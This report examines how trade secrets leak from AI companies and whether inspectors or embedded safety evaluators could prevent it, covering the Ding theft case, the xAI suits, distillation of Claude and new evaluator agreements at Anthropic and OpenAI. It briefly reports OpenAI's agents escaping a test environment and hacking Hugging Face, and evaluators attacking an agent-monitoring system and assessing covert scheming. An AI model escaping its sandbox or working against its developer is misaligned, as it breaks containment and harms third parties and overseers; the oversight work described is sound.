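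Rivals take longer to build on an idea than to hear of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study that tracks citations to scientific papers, finds that the most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This is consistent with Mansfield's findings, because his firms reported when rivals had the information, not when they used it. But citations track only published work, so they miss anything a company keeps secret.

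Lawful leakage limits how much an inspection can reduce total leakage. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of learning a secret lawfully within a year and, independently, a 10% chance of stealing it. The background leakage B, the chance that the rival gets the secret by either route, is then 37%. An inspection that halves the chance of theft lowers B only to 33.5%, a reduction of about 9%.

### Why most defendants are employees

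A 2011 study of state courts by Almeling and the same co-authors found that the *alleged* misappropriator was an employee or business partner in 93% of cases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Just the Stats Please Round II*. The study analysed 2,077 state appellate decisions from 1995 to 2009 and coded 358 of them in detail, according to *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (2011). The 93% is therefore a share of accusations in cases that reached an appeal. Lawyers often cite it as the share of trade-secret theft committed by employees and business partners. Aber Law Firm's *Survey of 358 Trade Secret Cases*, for example, uses it to tell software companies that the thieves are not anonymous hackers.

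Other court studies find a similar pattern. Almeling and colleagues' federal study coded 394 written opinions from 1950 to 2008, and in over 85% of the cases the accused was an employee or business partner. Levine and Seaman (2019) examined nearly 500 new lawsuits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave owners of trade secrets a civil claim in federal court. The typical case involved a former employee who had allegedly taken secrets to a competitor. Because these cases were newly filed, the pattern cannot come only from which lawsuits last long enough to produce an opinion.

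Employees' large share of the defendants could come from which thefts lead to a lawsuit. The owner has to notice the theft, work out who did it, decide that a lawsuit is worth the cost and find a defendant whom a court can reach. An employee who forwards documents to a personal email account before resigning often leaves a digital trail, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) notes. The company also already knows the employee's name and address, but it may know neither for a hacker working for a foreign government. If employees and foreign hackers each stole 100 secrets, and the owners sued over 28 of the employees' thefts but only two of the hackers', employees would be the defendants in 93% of the lawsuits despite committing half the thefts.

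A lawsuit does not prove that a theft took place. In the federal study, defendants won more than half of the decisions on summary judgment, in which a judge rules without a full trial. In the state study, owners of trade secrets won 41% of the appellate decisions, according to the employment-law firm Littler. An owner can lose because the information was never secret, or because nobody took it. Much of the disputed information is also unlike a training method. About 70% of the state cases concerned business information such as customer lists, and about 30% concerned technical information, though the federal cases were split evenly between the two.

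The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of theft, because it can rise when the law changes or companies become more willing to sue, even if theft doesn't increase. Trade secret claims in US federal district courts reached new highs in 2025, according to *Beyond the Headline Trends* (Rivera and Masarek, 2026). Federal cases had already doubled between 1988 and 1995, and again by 2004. But about two-thirds of the new cases filed from 2017 to 2019 included a claim under the 2016 Act, and James Gale, a lawyer quoted in an article on Littler's website, said that many of them would previously have gone to state courts. Barnes & Thornburg also say that some large companies now sue repeatedly as a strategy.

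### Thefts that nobody notices

Surveys can pick up thefts that never reach a court. *Befragung zu Industrie- und Wirtschaftsspionage in Deutschland* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) used a panel run by Germany's Institute for Employment Research and found that 9% of German establishments had been targeted by an espionage attack in the previous five years. About half of the suspected cases were attacks on computer systems, far more than the court studies suggest. Innovative and exporting companies in competitive markets were victims especially often.

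Surveys can count only the thefts that respondents know about or suspect. Managing IP's *Report reveals growing importance of trade secrets* describes a survey of 400 executives published by the law firm Baker McKenzie, in which 20% said their company had had trade secrets stolen and another 11% did not know. A firm that sells legal advice has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the 11% suggest that theft can be hard to detect. Only a third of the companies kept an inventory of their trade secrets. The rest would have struggled to say what had been stolen, especially since copying a file leaves the original in place.

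The Stasi records allow a rare comparison between what a thief took and what the victims noticed. Glitz and Meyersson report that few of the informants engaged in industrial espionage were ever exposed, even though East Germany had deeply penetrated the West German economy. If someone had surveyed West German companies in the 1980s, most of the victims would probably have honestly said that nobody was spying on them.

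Surveys can also overcount theft, because some suspected cases will be false alarms and some attacks will obtain nothing of value. Unnoticed thefts probably outnumber these cases, at least where a capable state is involved, but no source here measures both.

### How large the background risk could be

Two of these sources give rough yearly rates under strong assumptions. If a leak is equally likely at any time and takes 12 to 18 months on average, as Mansfield found for development decisions, the chance of a leak within a year is between 49% and 63%. The German survey implies a much lower rate. Its 9% chance over five years is about 1.9% a year if an establishment faces the same risk every year.

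Mansfield's figure is about a piece of news and includes every lawful way it can get out. The German figure is the chance that an establishment notices or suspects any attack, and it includes many establishments with little worth stealing, so it does not give the risk to any one secret. The risk to a particular secret at an innovative company may be higher, because such companies face more attacks than average and miss some of them, or lower, because an attacker who gets in may still leave without that secret.

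If both figures were used as values of B, and inspections removed a quarter of the leakage, the break-even chance of a leak through the inspectors would range from about 0.5% to 30%. Almost no inspector would be acceptable at the low end of that range, but even quite careless ones would be at the high end.

The evidence does make values of B near zero or 1 less plausible. A B near zero is hard to defend for technology companies in general, given how much the Stasi obtained and how quickly rivals learned what Mansfield's firms were doing. A B near 1, which the case for whole-lab inspection depends on, has some support over longer periods. At Mansfield's pace, rivals would know about 86% to 95% of development decisions within three years. But he measured how fast rivals learned about decisions and new products, and they can learn much of a product's design once it is on sale. A training trick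 that leaves no trace in the finished model should leak more slowly, unless the people who know it change jobs or talk.

None of these sources gives a yearly rate for AI companies. The older studies are especially unhelpful about model weights because they cover nothing closely comparable. An engineer cannot pass on a weight file in conversation or memorize it and take it to a new employer, so Mansfield's rates would probably be too high for a well-guarded model. However, a thief who only wants to run a copied model does not need the capable engineers that East Germany needed to use stolen designs.

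## Known thefts and leaks at AI companies

Most of what the public knows about thefts from AI companies comes from a few court cases, some newspaper reports and the companies' own accusations. There are too few known cases to estimate a yearly rate, and a company that notices a theft can often keep quiet about it. But the known cases show how particular secrets got out, and therefore whether an inspector could have spotted the weakness first.

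### The engineer who copied Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the supercomputing data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about their hardware and software. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 such files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

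Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's own network, none of which required hacking. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

The documents described the AI chips that Google designs itself, the machines it builds around another company's graphics chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of this is a trained model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that stolen chip designs have limited value to anyone without access to the most advanced chip factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The software designs can be used without access to those factories.

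Google caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the 1,000 earlier files. Less than a week later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google searched his network history only after learning, around 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, the first of which was just over 19 months old.

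Google restricted these documents to staff who needed them for their work, monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, limited access from China and trained its employees to protect secrets. Prosecutors had a reason to present these measures favourably, because information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Even so, an auditor who checked only whether such controls existed would probably have passed the company.

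An inspector who tested the controls might have done better. The inspector could have copied harmless documents through Notes to see whether an alarm went off, or searched the transfer logs for unusual uploads to personal accounts. Google did find Ding's uploads when it searched his history. Neither test requires much access to Google's secrets. A transfer log can show who sent a file where without showing what is in it.

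Ding's badge might also have exposed him. On three days in December 2023, a colleague scanned it at the entrance to his American office while he was in China. Google had an automatic alert for employees who seemed to badge in at one place and log on from another, but the indictment does not mention whether it went off. Around 29 December, Google's investigators discovered the colleague's scans by watching camera footage.

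A yearly inspection would have limited the damage more than prevented it. The main uploads lasted 346 days, so an inspection on a random date each year would very likely have taken place during them. But if Ding copied files at a steady pace, he would on average already have taken about half of them by then.

### What the Ding case proved

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage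 requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence of this was insufficient.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

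Accounts of how much he took also vary. The indictment listed more than 1,000 files containing confidential information, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 files at trial. The Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages.

In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, plus more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the additional fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500. Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the offence was. Inspections are supposed to protect technology partly by deterring theft, but raising a thief's chance of getting caught deters less if the likely punishment is a few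 months in prison and the reward is a company of his own.

Then, in October, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's business contacts: Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

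A court has established that an insider, Ding, stole trade secrets from a frontier AI company, but not that he did it for the Chinese state. It is also unclear how much any Chinese company gained. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but a conviction for theft does not require proof that anyone used the stolen secrets.

### Engineers who left xAI for OpenAI

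According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI sued Li, and in September 2025 it also sued OpenAI.

xAI's suit against OpenAI failed twice. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains why the alleged copying was not enough. Some American courts accept that an employee who moves to a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's do not. In California, the old employer has to show that the new company itself acquired,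 disclosed or used the secret, even if the employee possesses it and is likely to use it.

xAI's next attempt concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training methods and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. In June Lin dismissed this version too, this time for good, according to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, she reasoned, and a court cannot infer from such a question that they are fishing for secrets. OpenAI says that it never obtained any xAI secrets and that Li never worked there.

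Neither ruling decided whether Li or Fraiture took anything. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate suit against him was still open in June. The FBI was investigating him in February, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*. The thefts therefore remain allegations, and xAI failed to make a plausible claim that OpenAI was behind them.

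The alleged leaks from xAI, through copied source code and a job interview presentation, call for very different inspections. If an engineer copies source code, the company's systems may record it, and an inspector can check whether anyone reviews recent downloads when an employee resigns. In Ding's case, such a review would have come almost eight months after he finished the main uploads, but it could still have led Google to the files before he left. A presentation at a job interview leaves no such record with the old employer. Courts may also treat it as ordinary recruitment, which makes it hard to tell unlawful leaks from lawful ones.

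### Break-ins at OpenAI and a data supplier

In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. The *New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024. It reported that the attacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, cites the breach in her testimony as a known theft of algorithmic secrets, but her source is the newspaper's report.

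A forum is worth attacking because an algorithmic secret may fit in a single message. An inspector could easily have found out who could read the forum and whether employees were discussing unpublished methods there. It is harder to judge whether that would have prevented the break-in, because the public doesn't know how the attacker got in. Restricting the forum would at least have reduced what a single stolen account could reveal.

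The attack on Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, took place outside those companies' systems. In April 2026 Toner told the Senate that hackers had broken into Mercor about two weeks earlier and taken four terabytes of data, much of which other developers could probably use to train advanced models. She based this on an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Her expert estimate of its usefulness does not show that any rival developer has the data.

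Inspectors examining one of Mercor's customers would have found Mercor on its list of suppliers, but they would probably not have found the flaw in Mercor's own systems unless the customer's contract allowed them to inspect those too. The breach also shows that one break-in at a shared supplier can expose material belonging to several competing companies. An inspection firm that kept files on several AI developers would create the same risk.

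### Weights that left with permission

Two early leaks involved model weights that the developer had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model that resembled those of the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

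These leaks did relatively little to help rivals catch up. Meta had intended to share LLaMA with hundreds of researchers and later published the weights of its successor, and Mistral's model was already out of date. But the leaks are the closest known parallel to a leak through an inspector, because each developer had given outsiders a copy for a legitimate purpose, under conditions that a single recipient broke.

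An inspector could have warned Meta or Mistral about either arrangement in advance, because each company knew that the weights were leaving its control. But both had already accepted that risk, so a warning might not have changed anything.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company that sells access to a model also gives competitors a way to learn from it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and uses them to train a weaker one. AI companies do this with their own models. Google, for example, distills its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Disputes arise when a competitor distills a company's model without permission.

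In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to figures Toner cites, the three used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a company that looked at each account separately could easily mistake many of them for ordinary customers. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation of their models, and OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025.

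*America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) lists three ways a competitor can use a model's answers. The answers may reveal the steps by which the model reaches a conclusion. The competitor can also add them to its training data, or score its own model's answers against them during reinforcement learning. All three uses help with parts of training, but none gives the competitor the weights or the original developer's training recipe.

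The evidence for these campaigns comes mainly from the companies that complain about them. Anthropic decided which exchanges to count, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The Chinese commerce ministry said in October, in response to the sanctions over Ding, that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. But three American companies have separately reported the same practice, and Toner, who has less of a commercial stake, considers the evidence strong. She is much less certain how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. She thinks it gives them some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up.

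It is also uncertain whether distillation is trade secret theft. The American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Toner thinks a competitor who used it to recreate a company's training data could be acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

Inspectors would discover little here, since the companies know that competitors can query their products. They could examine how quickly a company detects and closes suspicious accounts, but Toner warns that many of the possible detection measures would also flag legitimate customers. Nobody can distil a model through a public service before the company releases it. Early access to the model's answers could give inspectors that opportunity, so they would need limits on how many answers they could collect.

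### Warnings that rivals already share

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about attempts to copy their models. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the arrangement a strong first step that needs more government support.

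This is a way for direct competitors to cooperate against theft without inspectors. A useful warning might describe the accounts, payment methods or patterns of questions behind an attack, none of which reveals how the defending company trains its models. Warnings could also help companies detect attacks that an inspector inside a single company would miss. If one group spreads its questions over three companies' products, each company sees only its own share.

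American competition law limits even this modest exchange. According to FDD, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but this assurance did not cover information that reveals business details or could affect prices. Toner writes that companies share some warnings under a 2015 law on cybersecurity information, but private conversations suggest that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing. The Trump administration proposed a government centre for exchanging such information in July 2025, but the centre still had no timetable in February 2026.

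Mutual inspection between American AI companies would probably run into the same problem much sooner. An inspector from a competitor who reads work logs and code repositories is likely to see product plans and costs, the subject of the 2014 exception. Companies whose lawyers hesitate to share a list of suspicious accounts are unlikely to approve such inspections unless the law changes or the government gives clear guidance.

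### What an inspector could have seen

The table sets out what happened in each case and whether an inspection of the AI company could have revealed the weakness beforehand. The last column is a judgement based on how the material got out.

| Case | What got out | How well established | Could an inspector have seen the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | A jury convicted him of theft; appeals are pending | Probably, by testing the alarms or searching transfer logs; a check of written policies would have missed it |
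| Staff leaving xAI, 2025 | Allegedly source code and training know-how | Unproven; a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI | Partly. Weak checks on copying are visible, but job interviews are not |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Employees' technical discussions | Newspaper report, repeated in Senate testimony | Partly. Broad access to sensitive discussions is visible; the way in is unknown |
| Mercor, 2026 | Four terabytes of data | Senate testimony based on a newsletter | Hardly, without a right to inspect the supplier |
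| LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Undisputed | Yes, but Meta had chosen to share them |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an old model | Confirmed by the chief executive | Yes, but Mistral had chosen to share them |
| Distillation of Claude | Answers to more than 16 million queries | Anthropic's accusation; Toner finds the general evidence strong | Yes, but closing the route would restrict paying customers |

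In the three clearest cases in the last column, the company already knew about the weakness. Meta and Mistral wanted outsiders to use their models, and Anthropic needs customers. An inspector's report would have added little unless someone could make the company act on it. How well an inspection protects secrets therefore depends on who can order changes as well as on what the inspectors find, and a company may reasonably decide that some changes would hurt it more than losing the secrets would.

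At Google, by contrast, an inspector could have found something the company had missed, and would have needed only fairly harmless access to find it. That is encouraging for security audits, but it doesn't support whole-lab inspection, which would open the documents themselves to a rival's inspectors. Toner draws a similar distinction for safety oversight. She wants companies to disclose test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, why they think their safeguards are sufficient and how far AI is automating their research. She notes that this list overlaps very little with the trade secrets thieves want, such as training recipes and full datasets.

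There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Toner's testimony gives examples of stolen algorithms, training data and hardware, but not of stolen models. The Mistral leak comes closest, although that model was old and the company had given a customer a copy.

Companies may guard weights better than other secrets. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which should make copying it more conspicuous than uploading PDFs. But the hackers at Mercor took four terabytes, so size alone is not much protection. A theft of weights may also have gone unnoticed, as Ding's theft did for 19 months, or a company may have noticed one and kept it quiet, as OpenAI did with the forum breach.

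If the risk to weights really is low, inspections can reduce it only slightly, and inspectors who handle the weights could easily do more harm than good by leaking them. Inspectors can avoid much of this danger by checking the servers, permissions and logs around a model without receiving a copy, whereas Meta and Mistral gave copies to outside users.

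## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing AI companies have to resident inspectors. They don't work for rivals, and they assess whether AI models are safe, not how well they are protected from theft. But they handle confidential material, so their experience is the most direct evidence available on whether inspectors leak it.

### How evaluators got inside

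In 2024 Anthropic gave employee-level access for research on its models to a scientist from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, the testers were competitors, but they saw only the models' answers, as any customer would.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests placed the models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. Anthropic thought such tests improve when organisations compare what they have learned. So the know-how the two companies exchanged was mostly about testing. Either company, like any paying customer, could have used answers from the other's models for distillation.

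METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained access in stages. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and an unredacted internal critique of it, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

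METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). An intruder or a disloyal employee there could, in principle, learn about unreleased models from all four companies. This is the same kind of risk as at Mercor.

Anthropic and OpenAI then let outside evaluators work on internal company systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff.

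CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which two researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". These precautions make it hard to copy many files, but an evaluator can still remember a method after handing back the laptop. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not say what it had removed.

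### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters. The researchers noticed gaps in the data they had received, and they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

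The material eventually included more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That is a lot of evidence about one incident, but it would be little training data for a competitor. By comparison, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns against its models.

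METR took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. After OpenAI commented on the report, the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

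If the investigators had left after the two planned days, they would have worked from incomplete records. Incomplete records could easily undermine an inspection meant to guard against theft, too. For example, an inspector with only part of Linwei Ding's network history might have missed his uploads. Companies that restrict inspectors' access to protect their secrets can therefore make the inspection less effective at protecting them.

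### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

OpenAI says its own investigation confirmed that three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns.

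Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. "I never shared company IP," he wrote in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and he called the firing pretextual. Korbak says OpenAI gave him a similar reason, his communication with METR, but only verbally and without details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

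OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the account that is worst for the employees is true, the confidential information went to a safety organisation rather than a competitor, by a route that OpenAI had not approved. That would have increased the number of people who could leak it.

The episode could also make evaluators less effective. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outside organisations, according to CNBC. Employees who are afraid to talk are less likely to tell an evaluator about a forgotten server or a colleague who downloads too much. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

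### What the companies and the evaluators wanted

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within days. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. As late as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. They feared that reports might reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from simultaneously working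 at another.

Each measure would stop a different kind of leak. An observer makes it harder for an evaluator to copy a document or open the wrong repository. The ban on working at two companies at once keeps an evaluator from taking discoveries straight to a competitor, but not from joining the competitor later. Control over publication can catch a secret that an evaluator has included in a report by mistake. It would not stop deliberate theft, because an evaluator who steals a training method is unlikely to publish it in the report.

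Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before made their own decisions about methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information from reports but was not asking to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

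Evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the conditions are independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Evaluators have a harder time insisting on such conditions than accounting firms do, because no uniform rules back them up. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a power imbalance between evaluators and the companies they assess, as well as possible conflicts of interest.

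Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that looks for scheming and deception in AI models, published principles for embedded evaluations at the end of September. It wants each evaluation to test specific claims by the company and to end in a public report. It also wants evaluators to have employee-level access, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

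To address the companies' worries, Apollo Research proposes that an independent third party examine the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Coe and Vaynman suggested much the same for arms control. Both proposals are vulnerable because a rival could infiltrate the third party.

Apollo also argues that evaluators should apply their expertise at several developers. AI companies do not compete on detecting scheming, so each has little reason to build the same skills separately. A ban on working at two companies at once would make this difficult, unless it applied to individuals and not to their employers. An evaluation organisation could then keep a separate team for each company, but it would need more staff and lose some of the benefit of comparing what the teams learn.

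None of these proposals removes the underlying conflict. Another person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that an evaluator may need information the companies consider crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, companies and evaluators settle it by arguing over redactions.

### The terms Anthropic accepted

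Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff were to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement in September that it would pay Accenture directly, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

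On 15 October, Anthropic gave METR much more specific rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

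METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, which include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

The list of categories, which includes architecture, suggests what Anthropic most wants to keep out of public reports. It restricts what METR publishes but not what its six employees see.

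METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. So the evaluators who see the most also have the most freedom to publish, which makes sense only if Anthropic admits people it already trusts. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's confidential documents since 2025. In May it also showed that it would criticise the company in public, when METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

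Inspectors from a rival state could not earn this kind of trust. The United States could not move Chinese inspectors up through three tiers based on their record, because a good record would not change the reason to distrust them, which is their loyalty to another government.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. It offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers. What each assessor gets depends on its task.

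| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to checkpoints and records of that run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
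| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company has adopted a ban on evaluators working for two developers, the ban cannot apply to whole organisations.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo limits exposure of the company's confidential technology. Apollo can query checkpoints, so it can study an unfinished model without taking a copy of the weights. It can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

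If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise, and notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

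Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

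OpenAI has good reason to be careful with internal messages after the 2023 break-in at its employee forum. Years of messages can contain far more algorithmic insights than one safety assessment needs. But an evaluator could also learn from them what employees really worry about. A search that returns only messages on an agreed subject would expose less, though someone would have to decide which messages are relevant, and OpenAI might decide too narrowly.

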